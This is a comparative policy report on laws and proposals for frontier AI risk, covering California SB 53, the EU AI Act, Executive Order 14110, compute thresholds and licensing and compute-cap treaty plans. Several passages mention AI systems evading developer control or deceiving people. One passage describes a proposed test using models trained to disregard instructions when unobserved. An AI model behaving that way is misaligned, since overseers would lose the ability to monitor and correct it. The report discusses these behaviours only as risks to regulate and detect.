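# How laws and proposals on the dangers of advanced AI compare across jurisdictions

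## What is being compared: kinds of rules and the terms they use

Laws and proposals on the dangers of advanced AI address what a company must do, and who can stop the company, if it trains a model that could help someone build a biological weapon or that could escape its developer's control. Governments began serious work on these questions in 2023, the year after ChatGPT was released. As of December 2026, the answers depend on whether a given document is actually a law, where the company offers the model, how much computation went into training it and, in some places, how much money the company makes.

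Both dangers appear almost word for word in California law. Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

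European lawmakers use a wider term, systemic risk, for large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. A general-purpose model can do many distinct tasks, and other firms can build it into many products. American statutes mostly use the term frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. These labels overlap but are not synonyms, as LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out, so a model can fall under one but not another.

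### Statutes, orders, codes, commitments, treaties and proposals

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating policy instruments as interchangeable. A statute can create a duty and leave later rules to specify how it works, while voluntary guidance can describe the same practice in more detail but carry no penalty for a company that ignores it.

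A statute is a law passed by a legislature. It binds everyone its text covers until the legislature repeals it, a court strikes it down or a higher law displaces it. In the United States, Congress can override state laws, which is called preemption. The White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress do this for AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is also a statute in this sense. A statutory duty can exist before anyone can enforce it. The Act's rules for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not fine anyone under them until 2 August 2026, the date of Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*

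A US president can issue an executive order without a vote in Congress, but *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that an order has legal effect only if it rests on a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president. Orders mostly instruct federal officials, and they apply to a company only where existing law allows it. They are also easy to undo. A later president can revoke an order, Congress can cancel the effect of one that rests on powers it delegated, and a court can find one unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* describes how George W. Bush revoked an order of Bill Clinton's in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in January 2009. President Biden's order on AI, Executive Order 14110, lasted from October 2023 until January 2025.

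A code of practice is harder to classify because it is voluntary but tied to a binding law. Independent experts submitted the EU's code for general-purpose models to the Commission on 10 July 2025, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The code binds only the companies that sign it, but the AI Act's duties also bind those that don't, and they must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) suggests that these companies compare their own measures with the code's, point by point, and warns that they may face more requests for information. The code is meant to serve only until the EU approves formal technical standards. The guidelines have a weaker status than the code, since they only explain how the Commission interprets the Act. According to the European Commission's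 *General FAQ*, they are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A voluntary commitment is a promise by a company, often made at a government's invitation. For example, twenty companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments linked to the Seoul summit of May 2024. The promise binds only the company that makes it, carries no legal penalty itself, and ends when the company changes its mind. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* alleges that each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments within two years. ARI campaigns for binding federal rules, so it has an interest in the charge. A legislature can also turn a promise into a duty. In SB 53, California's legislature found that the major developers already published safety plans voluntarily, and it required large developers to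 write, publish and comply with such plans.

A treaty is made by states and binds those that ratify it. It affects companies only through what those states then do. Signing is a separate step that comes before ratification, and a state leaves a treaty by renouncing it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation distinct from the EU, has a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which it describes as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Ratification has been slower. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists no date of entry into force beside that ratification. According to *Framework Convention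 on Artificial Intelligence* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the convention enters into force at least three months after it has five ratifications, three of them by Council of Europe members.

A proposal can come from anyone and is not legally binding. Examples include a researcher's paper, the model transparency law that the AI company Anthropic drafted for legislators, and a bill that has passed both houses of a legislature but has not been signed. California's SB 1047 reached that stage in 2024, and the governor vetoed it. Some proposals are enacted, but legislators often change the text considerably first.

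### Six questions to ask of any rule

Knowing what kind of document a rule is in leaves most of its content open. Six questions bring that out:

1. Who is covered? SB 53 places duties on developers alone. SB 1047 would also have reached the operators of large computing clusters and the auditors who check developers' work.
2. Which harms count? California's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion is narrow beside the EU's code, which adds societal risks such as large-scale manipulation.
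3. What must the developer do? The commonest duty is to have a safety framework, a written plan for finding, measuring and reducing severe risks. CSIS found one in all nine of the frameworks it compared.
4. Who checks? It may be the company itself, an outside auditor or a public body such as the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.
5. What is the penalty? For breaches of the EU's rules on these models, the Commission can impose a fine of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
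6. Can government stop a model? The Commission can require a company to recall one from the market. A duty on developers to be able to shut down their own models, such as SB 1047 contained, is a separate matter from a power of officials to order it.

The nine frameworks in CSIS's comparison agree far more on what developers must do than on who is covered or which harms count.

### Training compute

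Many of these rules determine who is covered, at least in part, by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* gives three reasons for using this measure: compute tracks capability closely among models of a given type, it is fairly easy to measure, and a high threshold leaves out small developers, who cannot afford such training runs. Compute is counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. CSIS and some other writers expand the abbreviation as operations "per second", but that is a measure of a chip's speed. The legal thresholds apply to the total number of operations in training, however long it takes.

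For an ordinary language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain the factor of six in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre. Running the model forward on one token takes about two operations per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about four operations per parameter. Each token therefore takes about 6N operations, and training runs through D tokens.

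Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25, above which the AI Act presumes that a model may pose systemic risk, but little more than a third of the 10^26 threshold in most American statutes. Based on this model alone, the company would normally be subject to the Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models but would have no duties under California's SB 53. To cross the American threshold with the same number of parameters, it would have to train on about 42 trillion tokens.

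Erben and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1 405B, a real model nearly the same size as the example, and got 3.8 × 10^25. A fuller calculation, which included the extra work of processing long texts, gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. For models known as mixtures of experts, which use only part of their parameters on each token, N should include only the active parameters. A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. The European Commission accepts either method if the result is accurate to within 30%, and an error of that size would not move the example across either threshold.

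Deciding which computation to count is harder than measuring it. The Commission counts the computation a developer uses to generate private training data, including samples it later discards. It excludes safety evaluations, exploratory research and the training of any parent model from which the new one learns. California's statute counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which train an existing model further. Compute is a proxy for danger, and critics doubt that it will remain a good one.

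### Before harm and after it

Some rules apply before anyone is harmed. A developer may need a licence to train or release a model, or may have to test it and publish the results. Liability applies afterwards. Injured people, or an official acting for the public, sue the company for damages, and the prospect of paying gives the company a reason to take care in advance. SB 1047 would have used both approaches. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the bill as requiring developers to submit safety plans and letting the state's attorney general seek damages from a developer whose failure to take reasonable care led to mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

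Fines fit neither category neatly. They follow a breach, but the breach may be a missing document that harmed no one. Incident reporting is also mixed, because it happens after something has gone wrong but may help prevent worse. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as an injury caused by loss of control of a model, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

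To write a rule that applies before any harm occurs, someone has to say what counts as a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this is hard because dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are most difficult to detect, and because experts disagree about how to measure them. Under liability rules, officials don't have to make that judgement, and developers choose their own precautions. But a court can award damages only for harm that has happened, the claimant has to connect the harm to the developer's conduct, and after a catastrophe the company may be unable to pay. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes letting developers accept advance rules in exchange for less liability. Private bodies authorised by government would certify developers who opted in, and those developers would be protected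 from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models.

### Regulating a use, a model or a company

Lawmakers also have to choose what triggers a rule. In Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill, the trigger was how AI is used. The bill would have required developers, distributors and many business users to write plans and impact assessments wherever an AI system affected people's access to things such as jobs, loans and health care. The argument for this approach is that it leaves developers free to experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that it spreads the burden very widely. On their reading, a small firm that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They add that the approach is poorly suited to the gravest risks, because a model's users would have difficulty finding out if it had learned in training to deceive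 people.

A rule can apply to any model with certain features, as SB 1047 did with its compute threshold. The burden then falls on a few developers, and everyone else can use the technology as they see fit. The drawbacks are that models change quickly and that some dangers do not come from any single model. For example, a developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or might run many small models together as one powerful system.

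Ball and Ramakrishnan favour rules for companies, which might apply to any firm that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They contrast drugs, which American regulators approve one product at a time and which do not usually become riskier after leaving the factory, with banking, where a lapse inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. They think AI developers resemble banks in this respect. Such rules could miss a small firm with a dangerous model. California's legislature conceded in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that it may then need to legislate again.

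SB 53 sets thresholds for both the model and the company. Its duties apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If the developer and its affiliates also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, the developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise its risk assessments. A start-up with less revenue would not need a framework, but it would still have to publish basic facts about its model, report critical safety incidents and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

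## 2023: the first proposals for licences, safety proofs and a cap on training compute

Between July and November 2023, before any law dealt specifically with frontier models, researchers, campaigners and two US senators published plans for regulating them. The plans ranged from safety standards written by governments, with licensing as a fallback, to a worldwide ban on any training run much larger than the one behind ChatGPT.

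### Why promises seemed insufficient

*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) set out the drastic plan. Miotti and Wasil, who both worked for the campaign group Control AI, wrote it in October for the governments about to meet at the UK's AI Safety Summit. They held that advanced AI could cause human extinction and that the danger came from "scaling", building ever larger, more autonomous and more opaque systems. Most AI work, such as cancer detection, involves no scaling, so they thought governments could restrict scaling severely and leave nearly everyone else alone. A revised version (Miotti, 2025) names Miotti as the only author and keeps the same proposals.

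Miotti and Wasil criticised responsible scaling policies, an early and voluntary form of safety framework that Anthropic and a testing organisation, ARC Evaluations, had just put forward. Their main objection was that these policies place the burden of proof on auditors, because development continues until a test shows that a model is already dangerous. They called this self-defeating when the danger is extinction.

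Miotti and Wasil also pointed out that nobody could hold a company to its policy. The company chose how much risk to accept, and it could break its own limits if it judged a competitor to be more reckless. Anthropic admitted that it did not yet know how to control the systems its policy labelled ASL-4, which they equated with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at a human level across a wide variety of intellectual tasks. Tests find only the dangers that someone has thought to test for, and people regularly discover new abilities in models that millions already use.

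They overstated their case when they wrote that these policies required no concrete commitments, because Anthropic's contained at least one. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues noted in *Affirmative safety* (2024) that the company had publicly committed not to develop models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse until its security made theft unlikely, or very expensive for a state. The commitment was voluntary, though, so the complaint about enforcement still holds.

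### One laboratory, a cap and a power to halt

Miotti and Wasil wanted governments to create a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) with the exclusive right to work on the most advanced AI. They called it a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, but it would follow national-security standards, with closed buildings, an isolated network and security clearances. Scientists from every member country would study how to control powerful systems, without competitors to race against. They could build such systems once they and world leaders had compelling evidence that doing so was safe.

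MAGIC would also enforce two compute thresholds. Only MAGIC could train a model above the higher one, the "moratorium threshold", which the proposal set at 10^24 FLOP, "around the size of ChatGPT". If training compute is estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, a developer with 15 trillion tokens of training text would reach that limit with a model of about 11 billion parameters. A company could train a model between the moratorium threshold and a lower "danger threshold" if it convinced a regulator certified by MAGIC that the extinction risk was acceptably low. MAGIC would not interfere below the danger threshold.

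Their reasons for this number are thin. *Taking control* cites a 1998 extrapolation that put human-level machines in the 2020s, GPT-4's score at the 90th percentile on the US bar exam, and forecasts by leading figures at AI companies that AGI might be a few years away. These are reasons to act soon, and they would support a cap of 10^23 or 10^25 just as well. Only one argument bears on the figure itself, which is that the vast majority of AI development used far less than 10^24. MAGIC would revise the cap over time. If it were too high, someone could build AGI outside MAGIC, and if it were too low, harmless work would suffer delays. (The paper has these two the wrong way round.)

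Governments would also need a way to halt development in an emergency, called a kill switch in the paper. Developers would register any project above a compute threshold in a government database. A small team of officials would watch for danger, with a direct line to the companies' executives and researchers. If the team judged that risk had passed a set level, it would tell the developer, or the firm supplying the computing power, to stop the training run or withdraw the model. Drills would take place every few months. In one suggested exercise, officials imagine that a new prompting technique lets ChatGPT's users commit dangerous cyberattacks, and OpenAI takes the service offline for a few minutes.

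A switch like this works only while the developer still controls the model. In February 2023 Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and offered its weights, the file of trained parameters, to researchers who applied. Within a week people had posted the weights on several websites (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, *Frontier AI Regulation*, 2023), and no official could have recalled those copies.

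The ambitious timetable called for one major country to impose a national cap and build the emergency system, for a treaty to be presented at another summit six months after the UK's, and for most major AI powers to sign it within a year. States that stayed out would face export controls on advanced chips and possibly sanctions. The UK summit produced the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm. Miotti and Wasil had said in advance that an adequate outcome would include agreement in principle to limit scaling, but the declaration contained no such agreement.

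### The draft treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, November 2023) provides the legal text for such an agreement, drawing on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. States that joined would prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of any AI system above 10^24 FLOP, whether civilian or military. The text makes no exception for existing models. A separate clause bans AGI and anything more capable, regardless of how much compute it uses.

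The draft sets the danger threshold at 10^21 FLOP. Anyone developing or using a system between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they followed appropriate safeguards, such as information security, outside audits and estimates of the probability of an accident. The threshold is very low. A model with one billion parameters would reach it after training on about 170 billion tokens of text, and the EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten thousand times higher. The draft defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers commonly train large models with less precise arithmetic, so a literal reading would leave out much of the computation that the treaty is supposed to limit.

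To enforce the cap, each state would report how much advanced hardware it had and where, in enough detail for others to verify what the declared sites were doing and to detect secret ones. States would also report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, protect whistleblowers and set up a hotline between leaders. But the draft leaves inspections by independent evaluators, and the international agency that would verify compliance, to later negotiation "in good faith", so the treaty could be in force with no inspectors.

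The treaty would take effect 60 days after the second ratification, even if neither state had an AI industry. A member could leave on six months' notice by declaring that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, which Miotti expected them to lower as training became more efficient. Once established, the agency could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. Later plans with similar aims include *A Narrow Path* and the treaty drafts of 2025 and 2026.

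### Standards first, licences in reserve

In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues had published a paper that proposed much less. Seven of its 24 authors were affiliated with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, though according to the paper, authors did not necessarily agree with every claim and their employers did not necessarily endorse it. They thought frontier models were hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a widely used model, and models spread quickly. They thought rules that applied only to particular uses, or only after release, would come too late.

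They wanted governments to bring together AI researchers, safety and ethics experts and consumer representatives to write standards that could later become law. At a minimum, a developer would test its model for dangerous capabilities, assess how reliably the model did what its users and developer intended, and let outside experts examine it. The results would then decide how the developer could release the model:

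- If a severe risk was incredibly unlikely, these rules would add no restrictions.
- If the tests were inconclusive, the developer would monitor the model closely for a period such as 12 months.
- If the model could help to create vaccines but also to predict which pathogens would evade them, the developer would have to check customers' identities and block certain uses.
- If the model could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture, the developer should not release it at all, and should consider deleting it.

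A lighter version of the assessment would follow every few months after release, because users find new ways to get more out of a model.

Anderljung and colleagues also suggested registration and reporting requirements, audits and whistleblower protection, so that regulators would know what developers were doing. On enforcement, they thought voluntary certification would help build expertise but would probably not be enough. A public authority could name offenders, fine them and, in egregious cases, bar them from the market.

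The argument for a licence is that it can prevent a breach. Licensing a model's release would resemble approving medicines, which companies can sell only after proper testing. The paper argued that release might be too late for the most dangerous models, because thieves can steal a model before then and a company may use one internally for months. It cited precedents for requiring permission during development. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before testing. Most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government, undergo security assessments and accept inspections. By analogy, an AI developer might have to protect its models from theft and assess the risks before each training run.

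They did not want licences straight away, though, and warned that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They reserved licences for activities with evidence of possible large-scale harm, where other approaches looked inadequate. One option for deciding which models to regulate was a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times Miotti and Wasil's cap. That much computing cost roughly $100 million at the time.

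The first of these proposals in Congress was for licences. On 8 September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a framework for legislation, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The text from Senator Blumenthal's office would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a developer would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and state attorneys general might share its enforcement powers.

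The framework went well beyond catastrophic risk. People harmed by AI could sue the company, and Congress would clarify that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI. Export controls would keep advanced models and chips from China and Russia. The senators never said what counts as "sophisticated", and CSET observed that legislators would have to define key elements before anyone could license AI firms properly. Blumenthal hoped for a detailed bill by the end of the year and told a hearing that "there will be regulation", according to *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, a release from his office. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) records the framework as a proposal that Congress did not enact.

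### What affirmative evidence of safety demands

A company could run all four of the programmes in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework without knowing how dangerous its model was. Miotti and Wasil went further and proposed a rule of affirmative safety, under which a developer would have to show, before training a model above the danger threshold, that the risk was below a set level. Ordinary law usually lets a company proceed unless a regulator or a court can show danger. The two rules lead to the same result when the evidence is clear, but when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, ordinary law lets the developer go ahead and affirmative safety makes it wait.

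Wasil and colleagues developed the idea in 2024, proposing that regulators list the risks and set a maximum probability for each. Their illustrative limits were 1 in 100,000 for a global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, 1 in 10,000 for large increases in discrimination, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. They gave no period for these figures and did not say whether a limit applied to each model or to each company. If the limit applied to each model, a hundred models with independent risks of 1 in 100,000 would together have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing at least one catastrophe. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, published later, does specify a period, giving 0.002% a year as an example limit for loss of control.

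The evidence could come from a model's behaviour, its internal workings or the way its developer built it. Behaviour is the easiest to study, but a model might behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggested a trial of the developer's tools for examining models' internal workings. Testers would prepare perhaps a hundred models, some of them trained to disregard instructions when they inferred that they were not being watched. All the models would give the same outputs on the chosen inputs, so the developer would have to use its tools to identify the deceptive ones. The best evidence would be a mathematical proof that a training method yields safe models. The developer would also have to show good security, an emergency plan and a workplace culture that takes safety seriously. International teams already assess safety culture at nuclear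 plants.

These proposals are modelled on nuclear regulation, but *Taking control* misstates its best-known number. According to the paper, a reactor's developers must show a less than 0.1% chance of increasing cancer risks for nearby residents. The actual goal of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), according to its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Reactor Risk*, is that the risk of fatal cancer from a plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. If a resident's risk from other causes were 20%, the plant could add at most 0.02 percentage points. Wasil and colleagues correct a similar misreading, about deaths from reactor accidents, in a footnote. The NRC's safety goal is also not directly binding. The NRC says that the policy statement containing it "was not a regulation", although it influenced regulatory decisions.

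A nuclear plant's licence binds its operator to detailed conditions on equipment, procedures and testing. Engineers estimate the probability of an accident by working through how systems can fail and what would follow. The NRC uses these estimates to complement its older approach of putting several independent barriers between the fuel and the public.

Aviation also combines probabilities with design rules. The US rule on aircraft systems, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, requires that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable" and that no single failure be able to cause one. For some combinations of hidden faults, it explicitly requires the applicant to show that the design is safe. The current wording dates from *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* explains how to calculate the average probability of a failure per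 flight hour and justify the assumptions and data behind the calculation.

The analogy therefore supports requiring a company to satisfy a regulator before it operates something dangerous, but it gives much less support to a numerical limit for AI. Engineers can list a reactor's pumps and valves and estimate how often each one fails, but nobody has a comparable list for a language model. Testing can't supply the missing estimates either. Even if a failure could safely be tested repeatedly, showing with 95% confidence that its rate was below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 independent trials without a single failure, and developers can't run trials of a catastrophe.

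Miotti and Wasil acknowledged that AI experts did not know how to show affirmative safety, and wrote that companies would have to find new ways to produce the evidence. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found that more work was needed even to tell whether developers' own capability thresholds kept risk acceptable. Wasil and colleagues conceded in 2024 that the study of models' internal workings had yet to produce findings that would meaningfully strengthen a case for a model's safety, but added that a poorly understood system is itself a source of risk. They quoted the physicist Richard Feynman, who wrote after the Challenger space shuttle disaster that the absence of harm from a fault so far did not guarantee safety the next time. This position is reasonable, but it means that a strict requirement would have worked, at least at first,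 as a ban on every model above the danger threshold.

### Objections and replies

A well-known weakness of licensing is that the regulated firms may come to control the regulator. Much of the expertise an AI licensing body would need is inside the companies it would license. Anderljung and colleagues suggested bringing many interest groups into rule-making, rotating officials between posts and making them wait before taking jobs in the industry, but accepted that the risk would remain. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted strong conflict-of-interest rules to guard against the same risk. Licences might also entrench the companies that hold them, so Anderljung and colleagues proposed subsidies for smaller firms and powers against abuses of market dominance.

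Miotti and Wasil avoided the problem of favoured companies by barring all companies from frontier development, but their proposal puts all of the power in one institution. Anderljung and colleagues worried that narrow political interests or authoritarian governments might abuse a regulator's power over frontier AI. That worry is stronger for an institution that is both the regulator and the only permitted developer.

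Another fear was for open research. Anderljung and colleagues proposed to exempt models below about 10^26 FLOP, so that academics and small firms would know the rules did not apply to them. But someone could publish a model just under the threshold and someone else could train it further. Anderljung and colleagues suggested minimal requirements for publishing models within a factor of ten or a hundred of the threshold, which would cover some open developers after all. Miotti and Wasil also said that most AI work would go on unimpeded, but that is hard to believe because the draft treaty would have required developers to satisfy a regulator at 10^21 FLOP. If 10^26 FLOP cost about $100 million in 2023, then 10^21 cost about $1,000, which a student could have spent on a project.

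Companies might also move to countries with looser rules. To address this, Anderljung and colleagues proposed regulating the models that people in a country can use, wherever the developer trains them, because few companies would give up a large market. This would not protect a country from a model that escapes or is stolen abroad, which is part of the argument for a worldwide cap on training compute.

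The cap would have to fall over time, because better methods let developers get the same abilities from less compute. If efficiency doubled every year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would after three years produce what once took 8 × 10^24, and the cap would have to fall to an eighth of its original level to exclude the same abilities. Miotti relied on the annual conference to lower the cap, which requires governments to agree each year to tighten a limit on their own industries. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a formula that would lower a threshold automatically as new models did better on standard tests, much as American law adjusts sums of money for inflation.

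Developers have since used far more compute than the proposed cap would allow. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took about 38 times the cap. Leading developers seldom publish the training compute of their newest models, but most American statutes on frontier models apply only above 10^26 operations, so any model they cover exceeds the cap at least a hundredfold. A government that adopted Miotti's text in December 2026 would have to withdraw all these models, because the draft bans possession and use as well as training.

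## October 2023 to January 2025: Executive Order 14110 and company commitments

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the UK's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park. The order took up one of the mildest ideas then in circulation. Developers of the most powerful models had to tell the federal government what they were training and how they protected it, but they did not need anyone's permission. AGORA classes the order (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI) as applying mainly to government. Apart from the reporting duty, which was the main exception, most of the text does instruct federal agencies, on subjects from hiring to civil rights.

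### The reporting duty

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) applied the duty to "dual-use foundation models". These were models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data, that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples included models that made it substantially easier for non-experts to build a biological weapon and models that evaded human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

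A developer can't be sure before training whether a model will fit that description. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied above provisional thresholds:

- more than 10^26 operations for any model
- more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth as many, for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA
- a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster in a single data centre with a fast internal network

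The cluster threshold is a speed, while the other two are total operations. A cluster at the threshold would take just under 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at full theoretical speed, or about a month at a more realistic 40% of that speed. It would contain roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development, has computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s.

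Developers had to report any training under way or planned, who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected the training and the weights from attack. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find a system's flaws. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance on these tests, a company had to report the results of any it had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities or a model's ability to copy itself. The section did not itself require anyone to run the tests, so a company that had not tested for a danger had no results to report.

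Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which allows a president to demand information from any person, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The first federal safety reports on frontier models were therefore legally part of a survey of defence suppliers. In a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register (2024), Commerce argued that makers of military equipment already used AI, so officials needed to know which companies could supply powerful models and whether those models were reliable and secure. It said officials also needed to prepare for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons.

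The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, called parts of the order a significant overreach. It argued in a brief that earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible supply and production crises, and that Biden lacked the authority for some provisions. This objection would have been strong against an attempt to control models under the Act, but it is weaker against a questionnaire because the Act expressly covers industry studies and defines national defence to include homeland security. The order ended before any court settled the question.

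Commerce sent a mandatory survey to developers on 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline. In September it proposed to make the reports quarterly. A company that planned to start a training run above 10^26 operations within six months would notify the department and have 30 days to answer the detailed questions it sent back. For seven quarters after its last notification, the company would have to confirm that it had nothing to report. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the paperwork. It planned a separate survey for biological models.

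Companies' answers to Commerce would have been confidential, so the public would not have seen them, whereas California's SB 53 relies on publication. Commerce never finalised its rule, and AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists it only as a proposal.

### Identity checks on foreign cloud customers

A foreign developer could train a model on American chips rented from a cloud company and still avoid the reporting duty. Biden therefore directed Commerce to propose rules for cloud providers. He did so under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and built on an order that President Trump had signed on 19 January 2021.

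Under the planned rules, an American provider would have to report any foreign customer who trained a large model with the potential for malicious cyber activity. The provisional test was again 10^26 operations, on a cluster above the speed threshold. Providers would have to cut off foreign resellers that did not pass on the same information about their own customers. Resellers would also have to check the identity of every foreign account holder and keep records of their names, addresses, means of payment and the internet addresses they logged in from.

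The Commerce Department proposed a rule along these lines in January 2024 but had not finalized it when Biden left office. Even if finalized, the rule would have required reports only about training, so a customer who rented American chips to run an existing dangerous model would have had their identity recorded but would not have triggered a report.

### What the order could not do, and what survived it

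If a company had reported that its new model helped novices make a pathogen, nothing in the order would have let an official delay the model's release or fine the company for going ahead. The Defense Production Act's penalties, of up to $10,000 and a year in prison, are for wilfully refusing to supply the information. Requiring a licence, as Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed the month before, would have taken an act of Congress.

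Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The revocation ended the reporting duty before quarterly reports had begun and removed the instruction behind Commerce's proposed rule.

The revocation left in place the Defense Production Act and Trump's 2021 order on cloud customers. NIST's published guidance remained available for voluntary use. The US AI Safety Institute, which Commerce had set up within NIST to test models, still exists as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CSIS reports that it still has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before release. Some tasks in Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 resemble those in Biden's order, though the testing it provides for is voluntary.

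### What companies and governments promised

Three voluntary agreements from the same period addressed how a developer should act after finding a danger, a subject the order did not cover.

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made commitments at the White House, and eight more joined in September. They promised to test new models internally and externally before release, protect unreleased weights, and publish reports on their models' capabilities and limitations. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Most of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation covered much the same issues. The order's reporting duty, introduced that October, overlapped with the commitments on testing and security, but it was legally binding and the reports were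 confidential.

Governments including those of the United States and China agreed to the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks from frontier AI and to develop policies based on those risks, while accepting that national approaches might differ. They also encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. The declaration placed no duties on companies and no legally enforceable duties on governments. Its most tangible product was an international scientific report on AI safety, whose interim version appeared in May 2024.

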